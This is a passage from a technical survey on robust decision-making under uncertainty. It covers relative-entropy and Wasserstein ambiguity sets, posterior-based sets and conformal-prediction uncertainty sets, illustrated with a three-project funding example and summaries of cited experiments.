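This is a strong result, since the problem does not require the answer to be a worst case over distributions. But it ranks methods by the values they report, and does not show which method's decisions have the highest realized value. With $r$ equal to $10/n$, for example, the firm would choose C, even if B were clearly better under any reasonable prior. Disappointment also counts tiny and ruinous shortfalls equally.

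The theorem also assumes a finite list of possible outcomes and independent samples from the distribution that will apply when the decision takes effect, which rules out distribution shift. It keeps $r$ fixed as the data accumulate, so the certificate stays roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2r}$ below the truth. With a radius of $\rho/n$, the certificate approaches the truth, but the risk of disappointment stays constant. Kuhn and colleagues report that the set with the data first also gives the least conservative bound with this radius, though only in the limit of large samples. They add that similar guarantees hold for a broader class of divergences.

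For finite samples, Van Parys and colleagues prove that the probability of disappointment is at most $(n+1)^k e^{-rn}$, where $k$ is the number of possible outcomes. This bound is very loose. With three outcomes and 1,000 observations, the radius $r$ must be about 0.024 to bring the bound down to 5%, and a radius that large subtracts nearly seven standard errors.

### Outcomes that never occurred

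The order of the two distributions matters most for outcomes missing from the data. If the observed distribution comes second and gives an outcome zero probability, any alternative that gives that outcome positive probability is infinitely far away. The Pearson divergence has the same property. Total variation does not, but Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature on it still restricts the set to observed outcomes. In most applications, then, the adversary can make a bad month more frequent but can't introduce a catastrophe that isn't in the records. The bootstrap had the same weakness in the insurance example.

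Suppose project B could also fail outright, at a value of −100, but none of the 32 pilots did. With the data second and $\rho=0.5$, the certificate is still 7.00. With the data first, the adversary gives failure a probability of 1.4%, and the certificate falls to 6.18. If the true probability is 3%, B is worth 4.8, so both certificates are too high, and 32 pilots would have a 38% chance of including no failure.

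The data-first set allows unobserved outcomes a total probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho/n}$, or about $\rho/n$. At $\rho=3$ this matches the statistical rule of thumb that an event absent from $n$ trials could still have a probability of about $3/n$. But the firm must know that failure is possible and estimate what it would cost. If it leaves failure off the list of outcomes, choosing a different divergence won't put it there. Sets based on transport distance instead let probability move to outcomes near the observed ones.

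### Ambiguity sets built from a posterior

A set that is likely to contain the true distribution can be much larger than a single decision requires. With 50 possible outcomes and plenty of data, a relative entropy set needs $\rho\approx33$ to contain the truth with 95% probability, which subtracts about 8.1 standard errors. For a decision fixed in advance, subtracting 1.64 is enough. Gupta (2015) proves in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this excess grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of unknown parameters.

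Gupta's alternative uses a prior and provides a weaker guarantee. Given the data, each decision that the robust method accepts must meet its true requirement with a posterior probability of at least, say, 95%. The set doesn't have to protect all decisions at once, because the chosen decision is fixed once the data are known. The same reasoning explains why the average gap of a posterior mean was zero, and both results depend on a suitable prior. For large samples, Gupta's sets are at most a small constant factor larger than the smallest convex set with this property. The weaker guarantee allows a smaller set when the requirement is linear or concave in the unknown parameters, as an average value is in the outcome probabilities, but not for some convex requirements.

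Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, use the posterior to shape the set itself. They start with a parametric family $P_\theta$, such as the normal distributions, and include every distribution $Q$ whose relative entropy, averaged over the posterior, is small enough:

$$E_{\theta\mid\text{data}}\big[D(Q,P_\theta)\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

For normally distributed outcomes and a value that is linear in them, the certificate has a closed form:

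$$L(d)=\hat m(d)-\sqrt{2(\varepsilon-G)}\;\hat\sigma(d).$$

Here $\hat m$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the decision's mean and standard deviation at the posterior's central parameters, and $G$ measures how uncertain the parameters still are. For a single normal variable with a weak prior, $G$ is about $1/n$. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $G$, the set is empty because no distribution is close enough to the whole posterior. To contain the true distribution, $\varepsilon$ must exceed $G$ by at least the divergence between the truth and the central model. The analyst has to estimate that divergence from the data.

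The earlier *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) builds a separate set around each plausible parameter value and averages the worst cases. For a small radius, this also amounts to trading off the posterior mean against a standard deviation. But the average doesn't correspond to any single worst distribution, and computing it requires many samples.

Dellaporta and colleagues compared the methods on weekly returns of 28 Dow Jones stocks. In each of 109 periods, they fitted a normal model to 52 weeks of returns, chose a portfolio and tested it on the next 12 weeks. Their closed-form method and the averaging method achieved similar combinations of return and variance, but the closed-form method took about 0.01 seconds per problem and the averaging method took more than 3 seconds. A third version, centered on the posterior's overall prediction for the next outcome, had a worse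 trade-off between return and variance than either. The results are good evidence that the closed form saves time, but they don't show how often its certificates hold.

Using a posterior also brings back the problem of misspecification, and Dellaporta and colleagues acknowledge that their sets are vulnerable when it is severe. If the family is wrong, the posterior concentrates on the member closest to the true distribution in relative entropy, but some distance always remains. A radius that shrinks as data accumulate will therefore eventually leave the true distribution outside the set.

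## Protecting against distributions close in Wasserstein distance

A divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, but does not account for how far apart different outcomes are. If demand was always 103 units in the records and will always be 104 in future, the relative entropy between the two distributions is infinite, just as it would be if future demand were always 3. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a change of one unit gives a small distance.

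### The cost of moving probability

Suppose project B had only two pilots, worth 4 and 12, so that the observed distribution gives each value a probability of one half. An alternative distribution gives one half each to 3 and 10. Moving the first half from 4 to 3 and the second from 12 to 10 costs $0.5\times1+0.5\times2=1.5$, where cost means probability times distance. Moving 4 to 10 and 12 to 3 would produce the same distribution at a cost of 7.5. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, which here is 1.5. In general,

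$$W(Q,P)=\min_{\Pi}\;E_\Pi\,\|\xi-\xi'\|,$$

where $\Pi$ ranges over the joint distributions in which $\xi$ has distribution $Q$ and $\xi'$ has distribution $P$. If an outcome consists of several numbers, such as the values of three projects, the norm $\|\cdot\|$ defines the distance between two outcomes.

A *Wasserstein ball* is the ambiguity set of all distributions within Wasserstein distance $r$ of the observed one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, explain why such a ball can contain the true distribution when a relative entropy set around the same data can't. If demand varies continuously, its true distribution gives zero probability to every exact figure, including those in the records. The relative entropy between the true and observed distributions is then infinite in both directions. The certificate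 of a relative entropy set may still hold, but not because the set contains the true distribution. A Wasserstein ball contains both continuous and discrete distributions. It also contains modest distribution shifts, since lowering every day's demand by 10 units moves the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of exactly 10.

However, the adversary can move less probability to outcomes that are farther away. In the earlier example, project B could fail at a value of −100, though none of the 32 pilots did. A ball of radius 1 lets the adversary move 1% of the probability from 0 to −100. If the true chance of failure is 3%, the true distribution is 3.24 away from the observed one, so the ball includes it only if the radius exceeds three standard errors. The firm no longer has to list failure as a possible outcome, but a small ball allows only a small chance of it.

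### The worst case in a ball

Finding the worst distribution in the ball looks like an infinite search. The dual problem replaces it with a search for a single price $\lambda$ per unit of movement:

$$L(d)=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\xi}\Big[v(d,\xi)+\lambda\|\xi-\hat\xi_i\|\Big]-\lambda r\right\}.$$

For each observed outcome $\hat\xi_i$, the adversary looks for a damaging outcome nearby and pays for the distance. The right-hand side can never exceed the true worst case. To see this, take any $Q$ in the ball and a plan $\Pi$ that moves the data to $Q$ at a cost of at most $r$. Then

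$$E_Q[v]\;\ge\;E_\Pi\big[v(d,\xi)+\lambda\|\xi-\xi'\|\big]-\lambda r\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min_\xi\big[v(d,\xi)+\lambda\|\xi-\hat\xi_i\|\big]-\lambda r .$$

The first step holds because the average distance is at most $r$, and the second because each minimum is at most the value the plan produces. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved that the two sides are equal when the value is the minimum of finitely many convex functions of the outcome. The problem then becomes a finite convex program, and in many cases a linear one. Earlier methods relied on global optimization, which was slow and could miss the best solution.

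Now suppose that the value is linear, $v=\sum_i x_i\xi_i$, and that outcomes have no upper or lower limit. Write $\delta=\xi-\hat\xi_i$ for the move. The adversary minimizes $x\cdot\delta+\lambda\|\delta\|$. The *dual norm* $\|x\|_*$ is the largest value of $x\cdot\delta$ over all moves of length 1, so $x\cdot\delta$ can be as low as $-\|x\|_*\|\delta\|$. If $\lambda$ is below $\|x\|_*$, longer moves always pay and the minimum is minus infinity. If $\lambda$ is at least $\|x\|_*$, the best move is to stay put. The maximum over $\lambda$ is therefore at $\lambda=\|x\|_*$, which gives

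$$L(x)=x\cdot\bar\xi-r\,\|x\|_* ,$$

where $\bar\xi$ is the sample mean. The adversary can achieve this by shifting every observation a distance $r$ in the most damaging direction.

For any value that is concave in an unbounded outcome, the certificate is similarly the sample average minus $r$ times the steepest slope of the value. If the slope has no limit, the certificate is useless. Suppose every observed outcome is 0 and the value is $-\xi^2$. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move 0.1% of the probability to 100, for an average loss of 10, or 0.001% to 10,000, for an average loss of 1,000. Moving less probability farther increases the loss without limit, so such problems need a bound on the possible outcomes.

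### The link to regularization

Statisticians subtract a multiple of a norm when they regularize a model. With a Wasserstein ball, that multiple is the average distance by which the data might be off. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, prove that robustness and regularization are exactly equivalent for models that predict a chosen percentile. For the distance used here, protecting the 75th percentile against a ball of radius $r$ is the same as adding $0.75\,r\,\|(\beta,-1)\|_*$ to the average prediction error, where $\beta$ contains the model's coefficients.

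The penalty changes the best decision only if it is larger for some decisions than for others. A retailer who sells at 5 loses 5 for each unit by which demand falls short of the order, no matter how large the order is. If demand is treated as unbounded, the certificate therefore falls by $5r$ whatever the order, and the best order stays at the 92 units of the earlier example, whereas the relative entropy set reduced it to 78. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn credit this observation to Vishal Gupta and suggest that it may explain why sample average optimization does surprisingly well on such problems.

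### Splitting the money among the three projects

Suppose again that the firm can divide its money among the projects, with sample means of 10, 8 and 6. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so the certificate is

$$10x_A+8x_B+6x_C-r\sqrt{x_A^2+x_B^2+x_C^2}.$$

Putting all the money in one project makes the square root equal to 1, so the penalty is exactly $r$ whichever project the firm chooses. If it had to choose only one, it would choose A at every radius. When it can split the money, moving a little from A to B lowers the estimated value by 2 and the penalty by $r$ per unit moved. The firm therefore keeps all the money in A until the radius reaches 2. It puts money in C only when the radius exceeds 4.47.

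This calculation does not use the standard errors of 4, 1 and 0.5. The Euclidean ball treats a fall of 3 in A's average and a fall of 3 in C's as equally plausible, although the fall is less than one standard error for A and six for C. Measuring each project's movement in its own standard errors, with $\|\delta\|=\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i/e_i)^2}$, corrects this. The penalty then becomes $r\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2x_i^2}$, the same as for the ellipsoidal uncertainty set with $k=r$.

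| Distance measured in | Radius | Share in A | Share in B | Share in C | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of value | 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 8.00 |
| Units of value | 3 | 77% | 23% | 0 | 7.13 |
| Units of value | 5 | 61% | 33% | 5% | 5.62 |
| Units of value | 10 | 45% | 33% | 21% | 2.46 |
| Standard errors | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 8.00 |
| Standard errors | 1 | 19% | 81% | 0 | 7.27 |
| Standard errors | 2 | 12% | 88% | 0 | 6.24 |
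| Standard errors | 3 | 6% | 51% | 44% | 5.45 |

The certificates 7.13 and 7.27 are nearly the same, but they come from very different decisions. If A is really worth 7 and B 8, the first division has a regret of 0.77 and the second a regret of 0.19. The Euclidean ball makes the firm diversify without making it more skeptical of its noisiest estimate. The choice of norm therefore matters at least as much as the radius for correcting the optimizer's curse.

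Some norms don't affect the decision. If the distance between two outcomes is the largest change in any one project, the dual norm is the sum of the shares. That sum is always 1, so every division of the money loses the same amount.

### The guarantee and its dependence on dimension

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's guarantee relies on a bound on how far a sample strays from the distribution that produced it. Let $m$ be the number of uncertain quantities and $\beta$ the acceptable probability of failure. For $n$ independent observations, with $n$ large enough and $m\ne2$, they set the radius to

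$$r_n=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)} .$$

The ball then contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\beta$, so the certificate holds for the chosen decision with at least that probability. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $m$ and on the tails of the distribution. The tails must be light, meaning that the expected value of $\exp(\|\xi\|^a)$ is finite for some $a>1$. Normal distributions meet this condition, but the exponentially distributed demand in the retailer example does not.

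With ten uncertain quantities, this radius shrinks like $n^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. The radius shrinks this slowly because a few points cannot lie close to everything in a high-dimensional space. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Wherever 1,000 observations fall, balls of radius 0.42 around them cover less than half of the cube. At least half of the probability must therefore move more than 0.42 to reach an observation, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 0.21. With a million observations, the same argument gives a distance of at least 0.10.

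As with uncertainty sets, however, the certificate can hold even when the ball misses the truth. A classical theorem by Leonid Kantorovich and Gennadii Rubinshtein shows what containment demands: every function of the outcome whose slope never exceeds 1 must have nearly the same average under both distributions. In ten dimensions there is an enormous variety of such functions, and the firm cares only about those that describe the value of a decision it might take. In the linear case, with $\mu$ for the true mean,

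$$x\cdot\bar\xi-x\cdot\mu\;\le\;\|x\|_*\,\|\bar\xi-\mu\| .$$

The certificate is therefore valid for every division of the money whenever $r$ is at least $\|\bar\xi-\mu\|$, the error in the sample mean. This error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if the variances are finite. In the cube, it is typically about 0.03 with 1,000 observations, a seventh of the smallest radius at which the ball could contain the true distribution.

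Later guarantees extend this reasoning to other problems, under different conditions, by comparing values instead of whole distributions. Zhang and colleagues obtain bounds of order $1/\sqrt n$ for percentile prediction, assuming only finite moments instead of light tails. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study values that stay within a range of width $b$ and have a limited slope. They compare the best certificate computed from the sample with the best one from the true distribution. The difference in either direction exceeds $2D_n+\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/b^2}$, where $D_n$ measures how varied the value functions of the available decisions are. For values between 0 and 1 and 10,000 observations, an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.012 gives 95% reliability.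 The number of uncertain quantities doesn't affect $\varepsilon$, but it can affect $D_n$. A firm that lets a flexible model choose among very many decisions may therefore need much more data than the $1/\sqrt n$ rate suggests.

### The portfolio experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested their method on a simulated market of ten assets, with expected returns ranging from 3% to 30% and higher risk for assets with higher returns. The investor sought to maximize the average return minus ten times the average loss in the worst 20% of cases. The researchers drew 200 datasets at each of three sizes (30, 300 and 3,000 observations) and used the known distribution to compute the realized value of the resulting portfolios.

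At every sample size, realized value improved and then got worse as the radius grew from zero. The share of datasets in which the certificate held also rose with the radius, and it jumped toward 100% near the radius at which realized value peaked. A moderate radius therefore led to better decisions and more reliable forecasts, and added caution reduced realized value only beyond that point. The researchers saw this pattern consistently but could not prove it. It may not carry over to milder problems, because the data were normally distributed, the future resembled the past, and the objective was strongly risk-averse, which left sample average optimization prone to overfitting.

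At a very large radius, the portfolio put 10% in each asset, an allocation that ignores the data. The three projects behave the same way. The norm used in this experiment adds up the changes in all the assets, so the penalty is $r$ times the largest share. The firm would switch from A alone to equal shares of A and B at a radius of 2, then to a third in each project at a radius of 6.

When the researchers chose the radius from the data, it fell roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. A hundredfold increase in data cut it about tenfold, whereas the formula for ten assets would cut it by only 37%. They concluded that the formula is too pessimistic to use in practice. They also aimed for a reliability of 90% or 75% by resampling the data. The Wasserstein certificates held noticeably more often than the target. Sample average optimization came close to the target once they subtracted a suitable constant from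 its modeled value.

### A shortcut between two known decisions

Choosing the radius from data means solving the robust problem many times. With five-fold cross-validation and 31 candidate radii, the analyst solves it 155 times, and for many value functions each solution is already hard because the adversary's search for a damaging outcome isn't convex. Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann (2026), in *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoid most of this work. They compute only the two extremes. One is $x(0)$, the decision from sample average optimization. The other is $x(\infty)$, the classical robust decision, which protects against the worst possible outcome and doesn't depend on the data. They then search the straight line between them,

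$$x_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,x(0)+\lambda\,x(\infty),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1,$$

and use cross-validation to choose $\lambda$ instead of the radius. The robust decision needs computing once, and each fold needs one ordinary sample average solution.

For the three projects, equal shares can serve as the robust end of the line, since the exact solution approaches them as the Euclidean radius grows. At a radius of 5, A alone has a certificate of 5.00 and the exact solution has 5.62. The best point on the line puts 60% in A and 20% in each of the others, and its certificate is 5.48. This is 78% of the improvement from A alone to the exact solution. The rest is out of reach because every point on the line gives B and C equal shares.

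Meng and colleagues bound this kind of loss when the value depends on the outcome only through $x\cdot\xi$ and its slope in that quantity is at most $K$. If no two possible outcomes are more than $D$ apart, the best certificate on the line falls short of the exact one by at most

$$r\left(1-\frac rD\right)K\,\|x(0)\|_2\qquad\text{for } r\le D .$$

The bound is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. In the simpler case of a quadratic objective without constraints, the method multiplies $x(0)$ by a factor between 0 and 1, much as the James–Stein estimator shrinks estimates.

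Their first test was a stocking problem with 8 to 20 products and only 15 observations of demand. The researchers shifted the test data by drawing each product's demand from a uniform distribution 20% of the time, because sample average optimization is hard to beat on this problem without a shift. Across 100 runs at each size, the heuristic achieved 85–110% of the full Wasserstein method's median improvement over sample average optimization, and it ran about a thousand times faster. The 110% came from the largest problem, where the heuristic's decisions did better than the full method's.

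The second test was to schedule 8 to 20 appointments from 10 observations of how long each one takes, with no shift between training and test data. The heuristic recovered 45–70% of the full method's improvement and ran one thousand to ten thousand times faster. This makes it useful when the full method is too slow, but the full method is the better choice when there is time to run it. Both tests also included ordinary regularization, which shrinks the decision toward zero. It did slightly worse than sample average optimization on the stocking problem and almost exactly as well on the appointments. The heuristic's benefit therefore came from moving toward the robust decision rather than from shrinking alone.

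### How a larger radius buys reliability

Some decision makers need a guarantee about each outcome, not just the average. Bomze, De Vicente and Küçükyavuz (2026), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*, consider a decision maker who announces a floor that the outcome must reach with a probability of at least 90% under every distribution in a Wasserstein ball, and who seeks the decision that allows the highest floor. In their experiment, the decision divided a budget among ten options, and the data were 20 simulated matrices describing how the options interact. They repeated the experiment with 20 datasets and checked each floor against 100,000 new matrices.

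| Radius | Average share of new outcomes that reached the floor | Datasets for which the share was at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 89.8% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 93.7% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 96.2% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 97.8% | 100% |

Every floor had held at least 95% of the time on the data used to choose it, so the in-sample figures did not show the problem. At a radius of 0.2, the floors almost meet the target on average, but more than half of the datasets produce a floor that fails too often. A user has only one dataset, and to make it likely that its floor holds often enough, they have to accept floors that are too low on average.

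Bomze and colleagues advise making the radius as large as possible to improve performance on new data. That advice is right only if the decision maker cares solely about how often the floor holds. Under their norm, every division of the budget has the same exposure. If all 20 matrices were identical, raising the radius would therefore not change the decision, but it would lower the floor by the radius divided by the permitted failure rate. At a radius of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the floor drops by 5. The best floor under the true distribution is about −8, so that is a large reduction to accept for raising the success rate well above the 90% the decision maker asked for.

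## Building uncertainty sets with conformal prediction

The floors that Bomze and colleagues computed held more often on the data used to choose them than on new data. *Conformal prediction* avoids this problem by using cases that weren't used to fit the model to set the size of the uncertainty set. It works with any predictor and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. Vladimir Vovk and others developed it from the late 1990s, and most applications to optimization use a version called *split conformal prediction*.

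### From held-out errors to a set

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the predictor on one part of the data and hold back $n$ cases.
2. Choose a *conformal score* $s$, a number measuring how far an outcome lies from its prediction, and compute it for each held-out case.
3. Sort the scores. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the score with rank $q=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, as the threshold $\eta$.
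4. For a new case, put every outcome with a score of at most $\eta$ into the uncertainty set.

If $q$ exceeds $n$, the threshold is infinite and the set excludes nothing. A 99% set therefore needs at least 99 held-out cases.

The proof of coverage is short. Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, give a version of it that requires only that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable. The analyst settled on the predictor and the score without looking at these cases, so the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, with ties broken at random. If its rank is $q$ or lower, it is no greater than $\eta$, so

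$$P(s_{\text{new}}\le\eta)\;\ge\;\frac{q}{n+1}\;\ge\;1-\alpha .$$

As in any robust optimization, the certificate holds whenever the set $U$ contains the outcome $u$. For whichever decision $\hat d$ the optimizer picks,

$$P\big(v(\hat d,u)\ge L(\hat d)\big)\;\ge\;P(u\in U)\;\ge\;1-\alpha .$$

The certificate remains valid even when the predictor is misspecified, because the held-out scores include the predictor's errors. A bad predictor gets large scores, which make the set wide and the certificate low.

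### Nineteen rounds of three projects

Suppose the firm has been through 19 similar rounds, each with three candidate projects, and later learned what all three were worth, including the two it turned down. Write $y_i$ for the worth of project $i$ in a given round. The firm scores each round by its largest shortfall in standard errors:

$$s=\max_i\;\frac{V_i-y_i}{e_i}.$$

For 90% coverage, the rank is $20\times0.9=18$, so the firm uses the 18th smallest of the 19 scores as $k$. If that score is 1.6, the set contains all outcomes in which no project falls more than 1.6 standard errors below its estimate. The lowest values in the set are $10-6.4=3.6$ for A, $8-1.6=6.4$ for B and $6-0.8=5.2$ for C. The firm funds B, which has the highest of these values, so its certificate is 6.4.

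The choice was not sensitive to the calibration, since any $k$ between 2/3 and 4 leads to B. Calibration gives the firm a budget figure with a known reliability. The 6.4 is a limit on what B turns out to be worth this time, including luck, so it is a stronger guarantee than a limit on realized value, which averages luck out.

Unlike shrinkage, the scores also correct for analysts who misjudge their precision. If all the reported standard errors were half their true size, every score would double, so $k$ would double too and the set would stay the same.

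The 90% is an average over the possible samples of 19 rounds, so the set built from the firm's own sample may cover more or less than that. With only 19 rounds, there is about an 8% chance that the set covers fewer than 80% of future rounds, if the rounds are independent. With 199 rounds, that chance is below one in a thousand.

### Why separate calibration fails

If the firm calibrated each project separately, using the 18th smallest of that project's own shortfalls, each lower limit would hold 90% of the time for a project named in advance. But the firm picks the project with the highest limit, and that favors limits that are too high.

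Suppose the three projects are worth the same and their errors are independent. A lower limit fails when it is above the true worth, so a failed limit is higher than any limit that holds, and the firm will pick a project with a failed limit if there is one. The selected limit therefore holds only if all three do, which has a probability of $0.9^3$, or 73%. With ten projects, the probability would be 35%. The optimizer's curse thus affects lower limits as well as estimates.

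Scoring each round by its *largest* shortfall prevents this because the set then covers all three projects at once. The firm could instead calibrate each project separately at 96.7%, so that the three chances of failure add up to at most 10%. But that takes at least 29 rounds instead of nine, and the resulting set is too cautious when the errors tend to move together.

### Valid sets can still be needlessly cautious

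Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any score, but a badly chosen score can lead to a poor decision. Suppose A's analysts report a standard error of 1 when the truth is 4, and the other reports are accurate. With independent normal errors, A's shortfalls dominate the scores, and $k$ is about 5.1. The lowest values are then 4.9 for A, 2.9 for B and 3.4 for C. The firm funds A with a valid certificate of 4.9, but it passes over B, whose limit would have been more than 6 if A's standard error had been reported correctly.

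Scores based on prediction error also count errors that don't matter to the decision, such as a shortfall shared equally by all three projects. If C falls far short of its prediction in many rounds, $k$ rises for A and B even though the firm would never have funded C.

In experiments, certificates from such sets are often far more reliable than the user requested. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* tests several sets on knapsack problems with eight items of uncertain value. At a 90% target, a box-shaped set contained the true values 90% of the time, but the limit it implied on the decision's regret held in essentially every case. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization*, likewise found that certificates failed much less often than permitted. They leave open how to lower the coverage so that the failure rate rises to the permitted rate without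 losing the guarantee.

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* presents a method that starts from a target value instead of a coverage level. Its experiments suggest improving the forecast first. Flexible set shapes can then reduce excess caution, but dividing errors by their predicted size can make results worse if those predictions are noisy.

### Learning the shape from the decision

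Chen and colleagues let the decision problem determine the shape of the set. Their score is the largest of several linear functions of the prediction error $\epsilon$:

$$s=\max_{j}\;\big(w_j\cdot\epsilon+b_j\big).$$

Each function adds one flat side, so the set is a polyhedron. The firm's score has this form, with one side per project and each slope fixed by a standard error. Chen and colleagues instead search for the slopes and offsets that give the best worst-case result on average, recomputing the threshold for each candidate shape.

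This search invalidates the coverage proof, because the shape now depends on the held-out cases. A shape that happens to fit those cases closely gets a small threshold and a favorable certificate, so the search tends to select it, and new cases fall outside the set too often. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage is limited by how much the scores' joint distribution changes when the new case swaps places with an old one. They fix the problem by freezing the learned shape and recomputing the threshold on fresh data.

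The experiments used simulated problems and data on the energy efficiency of buildings. With recalibration, the method's coverage was close to the 90% target, and its worst-case cost was competitive with or lower than that of the other valid methods. Without recalibration, coverage sometimes fell below the target. Training sets to have a small volume did not reliably lead to better decisions, since a small set can still contain outcomes with a high cost.

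The evidence that the method improves the certificate is stronger than the evidence that it improves the decision, because the method is trained to improve the worst case and its advantage in regret was less consistent. The method can also be slow. On the linear test problem, a solver confirmed the best shape within 30 minutes in only 3 of 20 runs, so the other 17 used an approximate search.

### Choosing among several models

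Bao and colleagues solve a narrower problem with a method called CROMS. An analyst has a short list of candidate models, such as diagnostic models trained at different hospitals, and must choose one to build the uncertainty set. For each candidate, CROMS calibrates a set, finds the robust decision for every past case, and averages the values those decisions would have had. It then uses the candidate with the highest average.

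The quick version, E-CROMS, uses the same cases to calibrate and to choose. This makes it somewhat less reliable, but the loss is limited and shrinks with more data. With four candidates and 300 cases, a nominal 90% guarantee falls to about 83.5%.

The full version, F-CROMS, keeps the 90% guarantee without splitting the data. For each possible outcome of the new case, it adds the case to the data as if that outcome had occurred, then repeats the calibration and the choice of model on all $n+1$ cases. The outcome goes into the set if its score is within the resulting threshold. Because the procedure treats the new case exactly like the old ones, it preserves exchangeability. Repeating these steps for every possible outcome is manageable for four diagnoses but requires shortcuts for a continuous quantity.

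In simulations, E-CROMS and F-CROMS both made better decisions on average than a model picked at random or a method that split the data. E-CROMS missed its coverage target when there were few cases or many candidates. F-CROMS met the target and lost little value, so it is the better choice when the list of outcomes is short.

### Calibrating regret instead of prediction error

*Beyond Prediction Residuals* uses *conformal regret sets*, which measure error by regret, meaning how much worse the chosen decision did than the one that turned out best in that round. The obvious score is the regret of the uncorrected decision. Its 90% threshold $\eta$ guarantees that, with 90% probability, the next uncorrected decision will have a regret of at most $\eta$.

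The firm can't use that score to compare A with the other projects. The set contains all outcomes in which A is within $\eta$ of the best project, including one in which A is worth a million and B is worth 8. The possible regret from choosing B or C therefore has no upper limit, and a firm that minimizes its largest regret over this set will stay with A whatever the data.

The method therefore uses SPO+, an upper bound on regret that is better known as a training loss for decision-focused predictors. If the firm funds one project and $j$ is the one that turns out best, the score in terms of values is

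$$s=\max_i\,(2V_i-y_i)-(2V_j-y_j).$$

To see that this is at least A's regret, put A in place of the maximum. The result is $(y_j-y_A)+2(V_A-V_j)$, and the second term cannot be negative because A has the highest estimate. The score also limits the regret of every other project. If $s\le\eta$, then for any project $i$,

$$y_j-y_i\;\le\;\eta+2(V_j-V_i).$$

With estimates of 10, 8 and 6, the firm has a 90% guarantee that A's regret is at most $\eta-4$, or zero if $\eta$ is below 4, in which case no correction is needed. B's regret could be as high as $\eta+4$. If the firm can fund only one project, the method always picks A, because the score doesn't account for A's estimate being the noisiest. If the firm can divide its money and $\eta$ is 8, moving a quarter of its funding to B reduces the largest possible regret from 4 to 3.

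The main experiment used knapsack problems with 20 items, where the decision maker could take a fraction of an item. One version of the method considered only the corner solutions of the linear program, while the continuous version allowed any mixture of them. The box and the ball are conformal sets based on prediction error and used with the usual max-min rule.

| Method, at 90% coverage | Average regret | 95th percentile of regret | Average of the worst 5% | Decisions changed |
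|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.6 | 38.7 | 60.6 | 0 |
| Regret set, corners only | 7.8 | 39.0 | 61.8 | 10.0% |
| Regret set, continuous | 11.1 | 35.1 | 52.6 | 99.0% |
| Box | 8.8 | 40.7 | 64.4 | 28.4% |
| Ball | 20.0 | 57.1 | 77.0 | 95.6% |

The continuous version cut the 95th percentile of regret by 9.1% but raised average regret by 46%. The corner version changed 10.0% of the decisions and did slightly worse than no correction on all three measures of regret. On this evidence, the regret certificate for the uncorrected decision is the most useful part of the method. Changing the decision makes sense only for someone who would accept much higher average regret to avoid the worst cases.

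### Who should use the max-min rule

All these methods except the regret sets choose the decision with the best worst case in the set. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, work out which decision makers should want to do that. They consider an agent who sees some information $x$, chooses a decision $d(x)$ and announces a certificate $\nu(x)$. The agent wants the highest possible average certificate, provided that

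$$P\big(v(d(x),y)\ge\nu(x)\big)\ge1-\alpha .$$

Such an agent cares about a low percentile of the results, called *value at risk* in finance, rather than the average. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only a prediction set with coverage $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha < 1/2$, the max-min rule is the best policy against the least favorable distribution consistent with that coverage.

Their second, more surprising result is that an agent who knew the whole distribution could do no better than apply the max-min rule to a well-designed set. If $d^*$ is the best possible policy, with certificate $\nu^*$, then such a set for $x$ contains every outcome $y$ with $v(d^*(x),y)\ge\nu^*(x)$. The set has the required coverage because the certificate holds with that probability. Since $d^*(x)$ is worth at least $\nu^*(x)$ for every outcome in the set, the max-min rule achieves at least the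 same certificate.

Coverage should average $1-\alpha$ but vary from case to case. The agent should use less coverage where raising it would lower the certificate a lot, and more where raising it would lower the certificate only a little. The Risk-Averse Calibration algorithm allocates coverage this way using a model's estimated probabilities, then adjusts one number on held-out cases. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the certificates are then lower.

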